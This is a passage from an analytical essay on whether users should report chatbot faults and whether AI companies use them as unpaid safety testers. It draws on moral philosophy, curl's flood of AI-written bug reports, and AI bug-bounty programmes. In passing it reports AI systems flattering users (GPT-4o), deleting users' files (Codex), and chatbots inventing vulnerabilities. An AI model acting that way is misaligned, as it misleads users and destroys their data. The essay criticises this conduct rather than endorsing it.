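The fiftieth report adds little because the company has probably acted by then, but a report that arrives before the company acts can lead to a faster fix. In the earlier invented example, a failure spoiled 1,000 conversations a day and produced two reports a day. Each report has a 5% chance of prompting the company to act, so the company takes ten days on average. One extra report has a 5% chance of saving those ten days, so on average it saves half a day and prevents 500 bad conversations.

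The time an extra report saves doesn't depend on the 5% figure. If each report had only a 1% chance, the average wait would be 50 days, and 1% of 50 days is also half a day. The saving does depend on whether the company would find the fault without any reports. If its own monitoring would take ten days on average, the extra report saves only a quarter of a day.

In the threshold model, the company opens an investigation only if it gets 100 reports in a week, so one user's report matters only if exactly 99 other people send one that week. The table assumes that people report independently.

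| Other reports in an average week | Chance that one more tips the count |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 1 in 3 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 25 |
| 150 | About 1 in 500,000 |

Users seldom know which row of the table applies to them. A user who thinks the number of other reports is equally likely to be any whole number from 50 to 149 would estimate a 1 in 100 chance that their own report is decisive.

With a threshold, one person's report contributes more if the count doesn't reset each week. A company that waits for 100 reports in total will eventually receive them, and an extra report brings that date forward by the usual gap between reports. At two reports a day, that is half a day, the same as in the lottery.

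A single report can matter on its own when it describes a rare fault that anyone can reproduce or check, such as Alexa's cleaning tip, because one employee can confirm the fault without waiting for a second complaint. A handful of reports was enough for OpenAI to investigate Codex's deletions.

A company may investigate a broad decline in quality only after enough people report it. Anthropic's investigation of Claude in August 2025, for instance, began only once complaints had become more frequent. One message saying that Claude seems worse is weak evidence, but it is more likely to be acted on if the sender includes something an engineer can check, as Stella Laurenzo did with her session files.

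### Small chances and large numbers

Philosophers have argued about this sort of doubt for decades, mostly using elections and shopping as examples. Parfit says in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore a tiny chance when the outcome would affect very many people. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Since there were about 200 million Americans at the time, voting was worthwhile for someone who cared about everyone equally if the better candidate's win would benefit the average American more than half as much as voting burdens the voter.

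Tiny chances also matter when people take them very often. In Parfit's example, a nuclear engineer ignores one-in-a-million risks. Because a reactor has many parts that could fail on any day, this would lead to a catastrophe fairly soon.

A popular chatbot has enough users for this argument to work, as long as the fault does real harm. If the fault is a trivial annoyance, the tiny chance that one report makes a difference may not justify spending ten minutes on a form, even if the fault affects many users.

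Parfit also warns against dividing up the credit. In his example, four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth who joins them adds nothing and could have saved ten other people alone, yet dividing the credit equally would count the fifth as saving 20 lives. Similarly, the thousandth person to complain about a well-known fault hasn't achieved a thousandth of the fix. They would probably do more good by reporting a smaller fault that nobody else has mentioned.

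Some contributions are too small for anyone to notice, even when they are certain to have an effect. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each have a pint of water, and a thousand thirsty men in a desert. If everyone pours their pint into a cart, each man gets a pint, but each contributor adds only a thousandth of a pint to each man's share. Parfit thinks they should all contribute, because together they greatly relieve the men's thirst.

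Reports resemble those pints when someone combines them to find patterns. Together, 390 comments from doctors showed which errors the AI scribe made repeatedly, which no single comment did. Parfit says that once the cart is full, a person arriving with another pint has no moral reason to pour it in. When OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, one more complaint about that version was like the extra pint, but a report that the restored version still flattered people would have been useful.

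### What one more report is likely to do

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan doubts that a large effect can be made up entirely of steps that nobody could notice. Suppose a torture machine has a thousand switches, each of which supposedly makes no noticeable difference. When asked about pain, the victim says "no" if every switch is off and "yes" if every switch is on. The answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference. By the same reasoning, if a company ignores one complaint but acts on 10,000, some number in between must be enough to make it act.

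Kagan's best-known example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to his orders. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders 50 more, and he would have ordered 50 if any one of them had stayed at home. Each customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25.

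This argument applies only partly to reporting. The butcher orders another crate for every 25 sales, but a company usually needs to discover a fault only once, so the second hundred reports may achieve almost nothing. Even if a company acts after 100 reports, a user can't assume that their report has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering that action. The chance depends on how many other people report, which the user has to guess.

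Kagan accepts that the argument fails for someone who knows how many other people will buy. If a customer learns that exactly 66 others will buy a chicken, buying one does no harm to chickens. Much the same is true of a user who finds thousands of identical complaints on Reddit and a statement from the company that it is working on a fix.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that an individual's chance of making a difference is often too small for this kind of reasoning to work. Part of his case, discussed in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that supply chains contain buffers. Someone who knows about these buffers may be confident that one purchase is far from a threshold and that its expected effect is well below the average.

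AI companies have buffers too, such as support staff who send standard replies and software that flags a type of complaint only when it rises above its usual level. Budolfson is probably right about a bare thumbs-down given for a general decline. His objection is weaker when one person reading the report can confirm the fault without waiting for a pattern. But buffers can also stop good reports, as Allan Brooks found.

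A second post on the same blog, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), answers Budolfson by asking how many people it would take to get through the buffer. It argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are also reasons for the whole group not to bother. Suppose it would take 500 reports to get a company's attention. At a minute each, they would take a little over eight hours in total, which is well worth it if they end a fault that spoils 1,000 conversations a day. The group clearly has a reason to act, but a single user who can't find the other 499 people may not have much reason to report.

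Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, says the doubt can be answered either by showing that an individual's act does make a difference, or at least might, or by accepting that it doesn't and finding a reason to act anyway. She takes the second approach, arguing that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. On her account, an act can help as long as the result might not happen partly because too few people act.

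This fits the weekend of complaints about GPT-4o quite well. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it would withdraw the update, and it might have waited if too few people had complained. People who complained on the Saturday could have helped even if no single post was decisive. Nefsky's condition also excludes reports to an inbox that nobody reads, since more reports would not solve that problem. But a user who knows that a report could help still doesn't know whether it would help enough to be worth the time.

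### Whether everyone should make a habit of it

A person who reports regularly can get a fault fixed even if most of their reports don't lead to a fix. If they report 20 faults that nobody else has reported, and each report has a 5% chance of leading to a fix, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The gains could be larger if many people made a habit of reporting. Suppose this raised the reporting rate from 1% to 5% of noticed failures. In the lottery model, the company would fix the earlier example's fault after two days on average instead of ten, sparing 8,000 conversations. For the fault that users hardly ever notice, the average wait would fall from about five and a half years to just over one. Something else would probably reveal that fault before then, but extra reporters are most valuable for faults of this kind.

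Wider coverage is less certain. If the norm mainly persuaded English-speaking programmers to report more, the company would hear sooner about faults in code but still know little about mistakes in Persian. It would also get duplicate reports, especially if it took weeks to release a fix and never told users that it knew about the problem.

More reports help only if someone can read them. In another invented example, a team gets 100 reports a day, which is the most it can properly investigate, and ten of them describe a real fault. A norm then brings in another 100 a day, of which only five describe a real fault. The team can't tell which reports are good before reading them, so it picks them at random.

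| | Reports a day | Real faults among them | Reports read | Real faults read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the norm | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| After it, same team | 200 | 15 | 100 | 7.5 |
| After it, team twice the size | 200 | 15 | 200 | 15 |
| After it, same team, software removes half the useless reports | 200 | 15 | 100 | 14 |

With the same team, the norm makes things worse. The last row optimistically assumes that the software never throws out a good report.

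Parfit argues that each member of a group ought to act if, among other conditions, the group would do the most good if every member acted. That is true of the people adding water to the cart, at least until it is full. It isn't true of a norm of reporting everything one dislikes, because the useful reports would get lost among the rest. A norm of reporting dangerous or reproducible faults that the company doesn't seem to know about would fit his condition much better.

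### How reports overwhelmed curl

The free data-transfer program curl has billions of installations. In September 2025 its maintainers were getting three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Seven experienced maintainers assessed the reports, and one of them usually replied within an hour.

By then, people hoping for a reward were using chatbots to write reports. Some of the reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The news site LWN reports that Stenberg began asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning them, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

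curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. A month later, the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", according to *curl security moves again* (2026). But curl had also changed the website it used for reports, which may have discouraged some people.

Then the reports resumed, and this time most were accurate. In May, Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that the quality was "way higher than ever before", as quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). By October the invented reports were "practically gone", he wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026). But on several days that month curl received about ten new reports, according to his weekly email of 24 October.

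Each issue takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw. The slides also quote a security company's example of a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing alone, at half an hour per finding, would cost $128,000.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this doesn't reduce the work each report requires. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before curl releases a fix.

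The next large batch came from an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join. On 5 November, the service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that weren't bugs, and one completely wrong report whose advice, if followed, would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

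curl's capacity has grown as well. In his email of 5 December, Stenberg says that more people will have contributed code in 2026 than in any earlier year, many of them with help from AI. But he has to spend more time reviewing what they send. That week Anthropic's scanner sent another 25 findings, and the maintainers put them all off until after their next release.

A large AI company can afford far more staff than curl, can use software to group duplicates, and doesn't have to investigate every thumbs-down separately. But the episode suggests that better reports alone won't prevent overload. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability, so a company that left all its sorting to software might misjudge how serious some reports are.

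According to Stenberg, AI tends to find problems that no user has run into, while users report things that went wrong when they were trying to do something. A user's report is therefore some evidence that the fault matters in practice.

### Which reports are worth the effort

The faults most worth reporting in writing are those that could injure someone, destroy their data or cost them a lot of money, particularly if the same request produces the fault again. It's worth a quick search to see whether the company has already acknowledged the problem. If it has, another report is useful only if it adds new information, such as another way to trigger the fault or evidence that the fix hasn't worked.

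A thumbs-down with a category is a reasonable amount of effort for a minor mistake. The same is true when a user feels that the chatbot has got worse, unless they can say when it changed or show an old answer beside a new one.

A useful report can be short. For example:

> On 3 March, Alexa told me to clean a washing machine with vinegar and bleach together, which can produce chlorine gas. I asked the same question three more times and got the same advice twice. I haven't seen this reported elsewhere.

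The user should attach the exact question and the full answer, name the product, and give its version if they can find it. They should leave out private details that don't affect the fault. It also helps to say how many attempts failed and whether a news story prompted them to try the question.

Using AI to help with a report is fine, but the user should check the result and write the opening themselves. Stenberg recommends a brief first paragraph by a human, followed by the details. He finds that reports written entirely by AI run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves.

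Whether someone has a duty to report depends on what they know and what they would have to give up. In another of Parfit's rescue cases, a hundred lives can be saved only if all four available people take part. Each of them ought to join, even if they could instead save 50 other people alone. Someone who seems to be the only person to have noticed that a chatbot gives out a dangerous drug dose is in a similar position, except that helping takes only a few minutes. I think they have a duty to report it, as long as there is a realistic chance that somebody will read the report.

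Users have a good reason to report most bad answers, but other considerations can outweigh it. A user may not want a stranger to read the rest of the conversation, or may be too upset to write about it. Parfit's argument for joint action also applies only to people who know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will do their part. Few chatbot users know whether anyone reads their reports. Companies could give them a stronger reason to report by publishing how many reports their staff investigate and which faults they fix as a result.

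## Whether users become unpaid safety testers

Reporting may do some good, but critics object that AI companies take users' valuable work without paying for it, that they release products too early because they expect users to find the faults, and that a report button makes a company look responsible while little changes. A good reply to one of these objections often doesn't answer the others.

### Work that users do for free

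In 1999, seven of America Online's 15,000 volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages for years of hosting its chat rooms. In *Free Labor*, the media theorist Terranova (2003) treats such work as both freely given and exploited. People built websites and ran discussions because they wanted to, and companies made money from the results. On this view, users who choose to report bad AI outputs can still be exploited, because free labour is voluntary by definition. *From Terranova to Terra Firma* (2023), however, calls debates about free labour's contribution to the economy exaggerated.

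Lanier and Weyl make a more economic argument in *Should we treat data as labor?*, which summarises a paper they wrote with Arrieta Ibarra and others. They say technology companies treat what people do online as a free raw material. Because a few companies collect most of it, a single user has no bargaining power, and the price stays low. They suggest unions that could negotiate for users or call a strike, and want regulators to consider a minimum "data wage". They also expect people to supply better data if they are paid.

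The charge that users are unpaid testers is strongest where a company pays other people to do the same task. OpenAI pays contractors to criticise ChatGPT's answers to improve the model. A user who presses thumbs-down and explains what was wrong may give it similar training material without being paid. A report that only gets a fault fixed is more like an ordinary customer complaint, because the customer also wants the product to work.

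Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, put a price on a comparable job, moderating Reddit. (This is not the Li who studied complaints about chatbots.) They obtained private logs from 126 forums, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 volunteers. The logs recorded when each action ended but not how long it took, so the researchers estimated its length as the time since the moderator's previous action, if that was 60 seconds or less. For other actions, they used the typical time that moderator spent on actions of the same kind.

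They then built a statistical model that predicted a moderator's hours from public activity, and applied it to all 21,522 active moderators, which gave an estimated total of 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate for American moderators on the freelance site Upwork, the work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The estimate is $1.0 million at the median rate in the Philippines and $4.4 million at the American average. All of these are minimums, because the logs leave out work such as answering messages and discussing difficult cases.

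Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for chatbot reports, although Li and her co-authors suggest using their method to value feedback on AI output. As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a company a million reports a month and spend a minute on each. That is about 16,700 hours a month, or roughly 100 full-time jobs. At $20 an hour, this work would cost about $4 million a year, slightly more than the Reddit estimate.

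This is real work, but each report is worth only 33 cents at that rate, and some reports are mistaken or repeat what the company already knows. "It only takes a minute" is a fair reply to most users, but not to the few who do much more. On Reddit, the typical moderator in the logs spent ten seconds a day, while the busiest 10% did 68% of the work. Reporting may be just as uneven. Stella Laurenzo, for example, analyzed thousands of Claude Code session files, which is more like consulting than pressing a button.

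### What companies pay for

AI companies pay people to find faults. The recruitment company Mercor has advertised two such jobs, *AI Safety Red Teamer* at $70 to $84 an hour and *LLM Red Team Specialist* at $60 to $90. Neither advert names the AI lab. The first job includes looking for unsafe behaviour and hallucinations, and the second includes finding where a model "looks competent but is quietly wrong". A patient who catches a chatbot inventing a drug interaction has found the same kind of fault, but red teamers also have to design tests and search for failures all day.

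Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Most of them exclude ordinary bad answers.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Dangerous cleaning advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Harmful actions by AI agents and some other safety flaws | $7,500 | Possibly |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Ways round its safeguards on biological threats | $50,000 | No |
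| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Not stated in its rules | No |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Ways round its safeguards on biological threats | $35,000 | No |
| Google AI bounty | Security flaws and abuse in its AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | No |

The biggest rewards are for universal jailbreaks, but ordinary users can't get paid just by sending one in. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI set similar conditions in July 2026, when it doubled its top reward for biology.

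Anthropic excludes harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty and asks people to email them instead. Google sends complaints about content to the feedback tools inside its products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company thinks a rewards programme is the wrong format for such complaints. A practical argument for this is that a security flaw in software can usually be fixed once, whereas a chatbot can give the same bad advice in countless wordings, and people could try to claim a reward for each. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google said it still needed ways to judge the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study them.

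OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to covering the problems ordinary users encounter. Under a 2024 copy of its bounty rules, the company offered no money for problems with a model's answers, apart from rare rewards for academic research. Under the programme it launched in March 2026, it may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A report that ChatGPT recommended mixing bleach and vinegar might qualify if the advice came from one bad web page, but a general tendency to combine cleaning tips would have no such easy fix.

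The programme also covers agents that take harmful actions, so someone whose files Codex deleted might have a claim. But according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward requires a severe problem that the reporter can reproduce consistently, along with clear steps for dealing with it. A user who has just lost 700 gigabytes of files is unlikely to want to reproduce the deletion.

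### The harm that comes before a report

Users have to get bad answers before they can report them, and that is probably a bigger burden than the time they spend reporting. In the earlier invented example, the company took ten days on average to act on a fault that spoiled 1,000 conversations a day. By then, 10,000 conversations would have gone wrong, and users would have sent 20 one-minute reports, which took time worth about $7 at the moderators' rate.

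Paying the reporters $7 wouldn't help the other people in those conversations. Some may have lost only a few minutes to broken code, but others may have been children or people in a crisis. A red teamer who asks a chatbot about suicide knows it's a test, can stop at any time and gets paid, while a suicidal teenager who asks the same question hasn't agreed to test anything. People in a crisis are also among the least able to report a bad answer, as Allan Brooks's case showed.

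Defenders can reply that reporters benefit from the fixes. Programmers often do, because they will use the same tool tomorrow, and Anthropic reset customers' usage limits after the Claude Code faults. Someone whom a chatbot has already seriously harmed benefits much less. Most of the benefit goes to later users, who may never know who reported the problem. Letting users discover that a model has become worse at writing code seems acceptable, provided the company fixes it, but relying on them to discover that a chatbot encourages self-harm is much harder to defend.

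### Whether companies test less because users report

A company could release a product too early without malice, because fast user reports make a bad release cheaper for the company and could give it less reason to test. In another invented example, a company suspects that a new model has a fault. Finding it before release would cost $1 million in wages and lost sales. After release, the fault would cost the company $100,000 a day and its users $500,000 a day.

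| What the company does | Days until the fault is fixed | Cost to the company | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 0 | $1 million | Nothing |
| Releases, and users report the fault | 3 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Releases, and nobody reports it | 20 | $2 million | $10 million |

Because users report faults, the company saves $700,000 by releasing the model untested, while its users lose $1.5 million. If nobody reported faults, testing first would save the company money. Reports are still useful, since they shorten the harm from 20 days to three. But a company that counts on them may skip a test that would have prevented the harm.

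User complaints can also push companies to test more before release. Complaints about GPT-4o, for example, led OpenAI to promise stricter pre-release checks. If users complain loudly in public, a bad release costs the company more than $100,000 a day, so testing looks like better value.

Proof that companies test less because users report problems would have to come mostly from inside the companies. The clearest proof would be a message in which managers shorten or drop a test because users will find whatever it misses. Comparing testing hours before and after a company added a feedback channel would also help, if the comparison accounted for changes in the models and in testing software. Researchers could also compare how thoroughly a company tests the models it runs on its own servers and equally capable models that it lets anyone download. A company can't take back a downloaded model,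 so if it tested the downloadable models more thoroughly, that would suggest it relies on being able to correct the others after release. It could also be more worried about people tampering with the downloadable models.

Public accounts of particular faults only hint at whether companies rely on users to find them. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it trusted trial users' ratings over its testers' unease, but that doesn't show that it expected users to find the fault. Before users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, OpenAI had warned that the model might take destructive actions. OpenAI may have been counting on such reports, or it may have thought the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

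Under its bounty rules, Anthropic treats flaws in research previews and beta features as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably means smaller rewards. The company may expect early users to find these flaws and not want to pay much for them. Equally, its own staff may still be finding them, and it may not want to pay twice.

Companies do some testing before release, and they pay outsiders for part of it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard the company had not yet released. But a company can test thoroughly for biological weapons risks and still test too little for flattery or bad medical advice. Without figures for how much testing each product gets, the claim that companies use their customers as unpaid safety testers is plausible but unproven.

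Longpre and colleagues accept that developers can't find every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in ways nobody planned for. This is a good reason to listen to users about faults that reasonable testing would miss. But it doesn't excuse a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which a better test would have caught, or mean that users should do the rest of the testing. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets also recognize the limits of in-house testing, and conclude that companies need more independent testers, including paid ones. Their argument is sound, though their employer, HackerOne, sells such services.

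Another reply is that customers complain about every product. That's true, and nobody thinks they should be paid for it. But drug companies must still run clinical trials, even though doctors will report side effects later. Those reports add to the testing that the law requires, so the comparison counts against any AI company that uses complaints instead of testing.

### Whether the button is mainly for show

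In July 2013, the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez received many rape threats on Twitter after she persuaded the Bank of England to put more women on banknotes. After more than 120,000 people signed a petition, Twitter added a button for reporting individual tweets and more staff to handle the reports. Within weeks, white supremacists were using the button to shut down feminists' accounts.

Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, use this case to ask what such buttons achieve. They think flags give a social media company "a volunteer corps of regulators" to find offensive posts among far more than its staff could check. They think flags also let the company justify removing or keeping posts by saying it acts on behalf of its community.

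The company keeps all the power. Users can flag a post to object to it and perhaps choose a category, but they can't use the flag to explain that the rule itself is wrong, or that a post is disturbing and should stay up anyway. Other users can't see the flag or argue with it. The company can cite flags when it agrees with them and justify ignoring them when it doesn't. In 2009, for example, YouTube kept up a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during protests that year, because it was newsworthy. The decision was defensible, but the people who flagged the video had no part in it. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a later study of people who flag posts, similarly says that flags can look like a commitment to democracy without serving the needs of the people who use them.

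Some of this applies even more strongly to chatbots. On social media, flags may help a company decide between one user's post and another user's objection. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's own model wrote it. A prominent report button can shift attention from why the model gave that answer to why nobody reported it. The button also doesn't show users how many other people have objected, or whether the company considers the answer a fault.

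Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code suggest that report buttons can lead to fixes. However, some of the fastest responses followed public posts, such as Jason Lemkin's about Replit. The charge that users become unpaid safety testers fits private channels better, particularly where people who report problems hear almost nothing back, as in CCDH's test.

Companies can treat people who report problems well when they want to. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security researcher's report within three business days and to try its best to keep the researcher updated. It also offers to credit researchers publicly and says it won't sue those who follow its rules in good faith. Its instructions for reporting a bad answer from Claude don't mention a reply. Identical treatment would be unreasonable, since ordinary reports are far more numerous and mostly less valuable, but ordinary users get very little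 by comparison.

The only good answer to the concern that users become unpaid safety testers is evidence of what the company did with their reports. Reporting may be quick and voluntary, and testing may have limits, but neither fact shows that the reports changed anything.

### What a fairer arrangement would cost

*Answers to reporters.* An automatic receipt costs almost nothing, but a useful answer takes staff time. Suppose 5% of the million monthly reports in the invented example include a written explanation, and each of those takes five minutes to answer. Answering them would take about 26 full-time staff and cost $1 million a year at $20 an hour. A company could spend less by grouping reports of the same fault and telling everyone in the group when it fixes the fault.

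Facebook had something similar more than a decade ago, a dashboard that showed people the status of each complaint. When Crawford and Gillespie tried it informally, they got an answer with a brief reason within 24 hours. A chatbot company that separates reports from users' accounts would need another way to reach those users, such as a reference number they could look up. It would also have to keep some answers vague, since explaining exactly how a safeguard failed could help an attacker.

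A company could publish how many reports it gets of each kind, how many a person reads, how long serious ones take to resolve and which fixes they led to. Counting these would cost little compared with building a chatbot. The greater harm would be to the company's reputation, because an honest company with a prominent report button will seem to have more problems than a rival that hides its button. Companies could also pad the list of fixes with trivial ones. Publishing the error rate in a random sample of conversations would make the comparison fairer, though someone would have to check the sample.

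Paying only for serious faults that staff can confirm, including faults in a model's answers, makes more sense than paying 33 cents for every report. Paying for every report would mostly attract people with software that writes reports. A company that paid $5,000 for each of 20 serious finds a month would spend $1.2 million a year. Google paid $17.1 million in bug bounties of all kinds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

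Paying rewards might cost a company less than handling the reports. Like curl, the Internet Bug Bounty found AI-assisted reports were arriving too fast and paused new submissions. Staff would have to reject invented reports and settle arguments about who found a fault first. Some people might coax a chatbot into dangerous answers that no ordinary user would see. A company could reduce this by asking for the original conversation and giving priority to faults that arose in normal use, but it would still misjudge some reports.

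Li and her co-authors suggest another way to share the profits, which is to tax companies according to how much they depend on volunteers. For chatbots this could backfire, because a company taxed on the time users spend reporting could lower its tax by making the report button harder to find.

To keep user reports from replacing its own testing, a company could commit to turning every serious fault that users find into a test for future models, and to saying publicly whether its existing tests should have caught it. It could also refuse to count user reports as a safeguard against failures that could kill someone or whose likely victims are children or people in crisis. It would then have to test for those failures before release and monitor for them automatically afterwards.

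The testers' wages would be affordable. Ten red teamers working full-time for a month at $90 an hour would cost $144,000. Delaying the release would probably cost the company far more, and users would wait longer for a model that may be safer than the one they have. These costs would be harder on a small developer than on Google. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the company had kept its promise, such as an independent audit of its testing records. Otherwise, a company under pressure to release a model could decide to leave the remaining problems for users to find.
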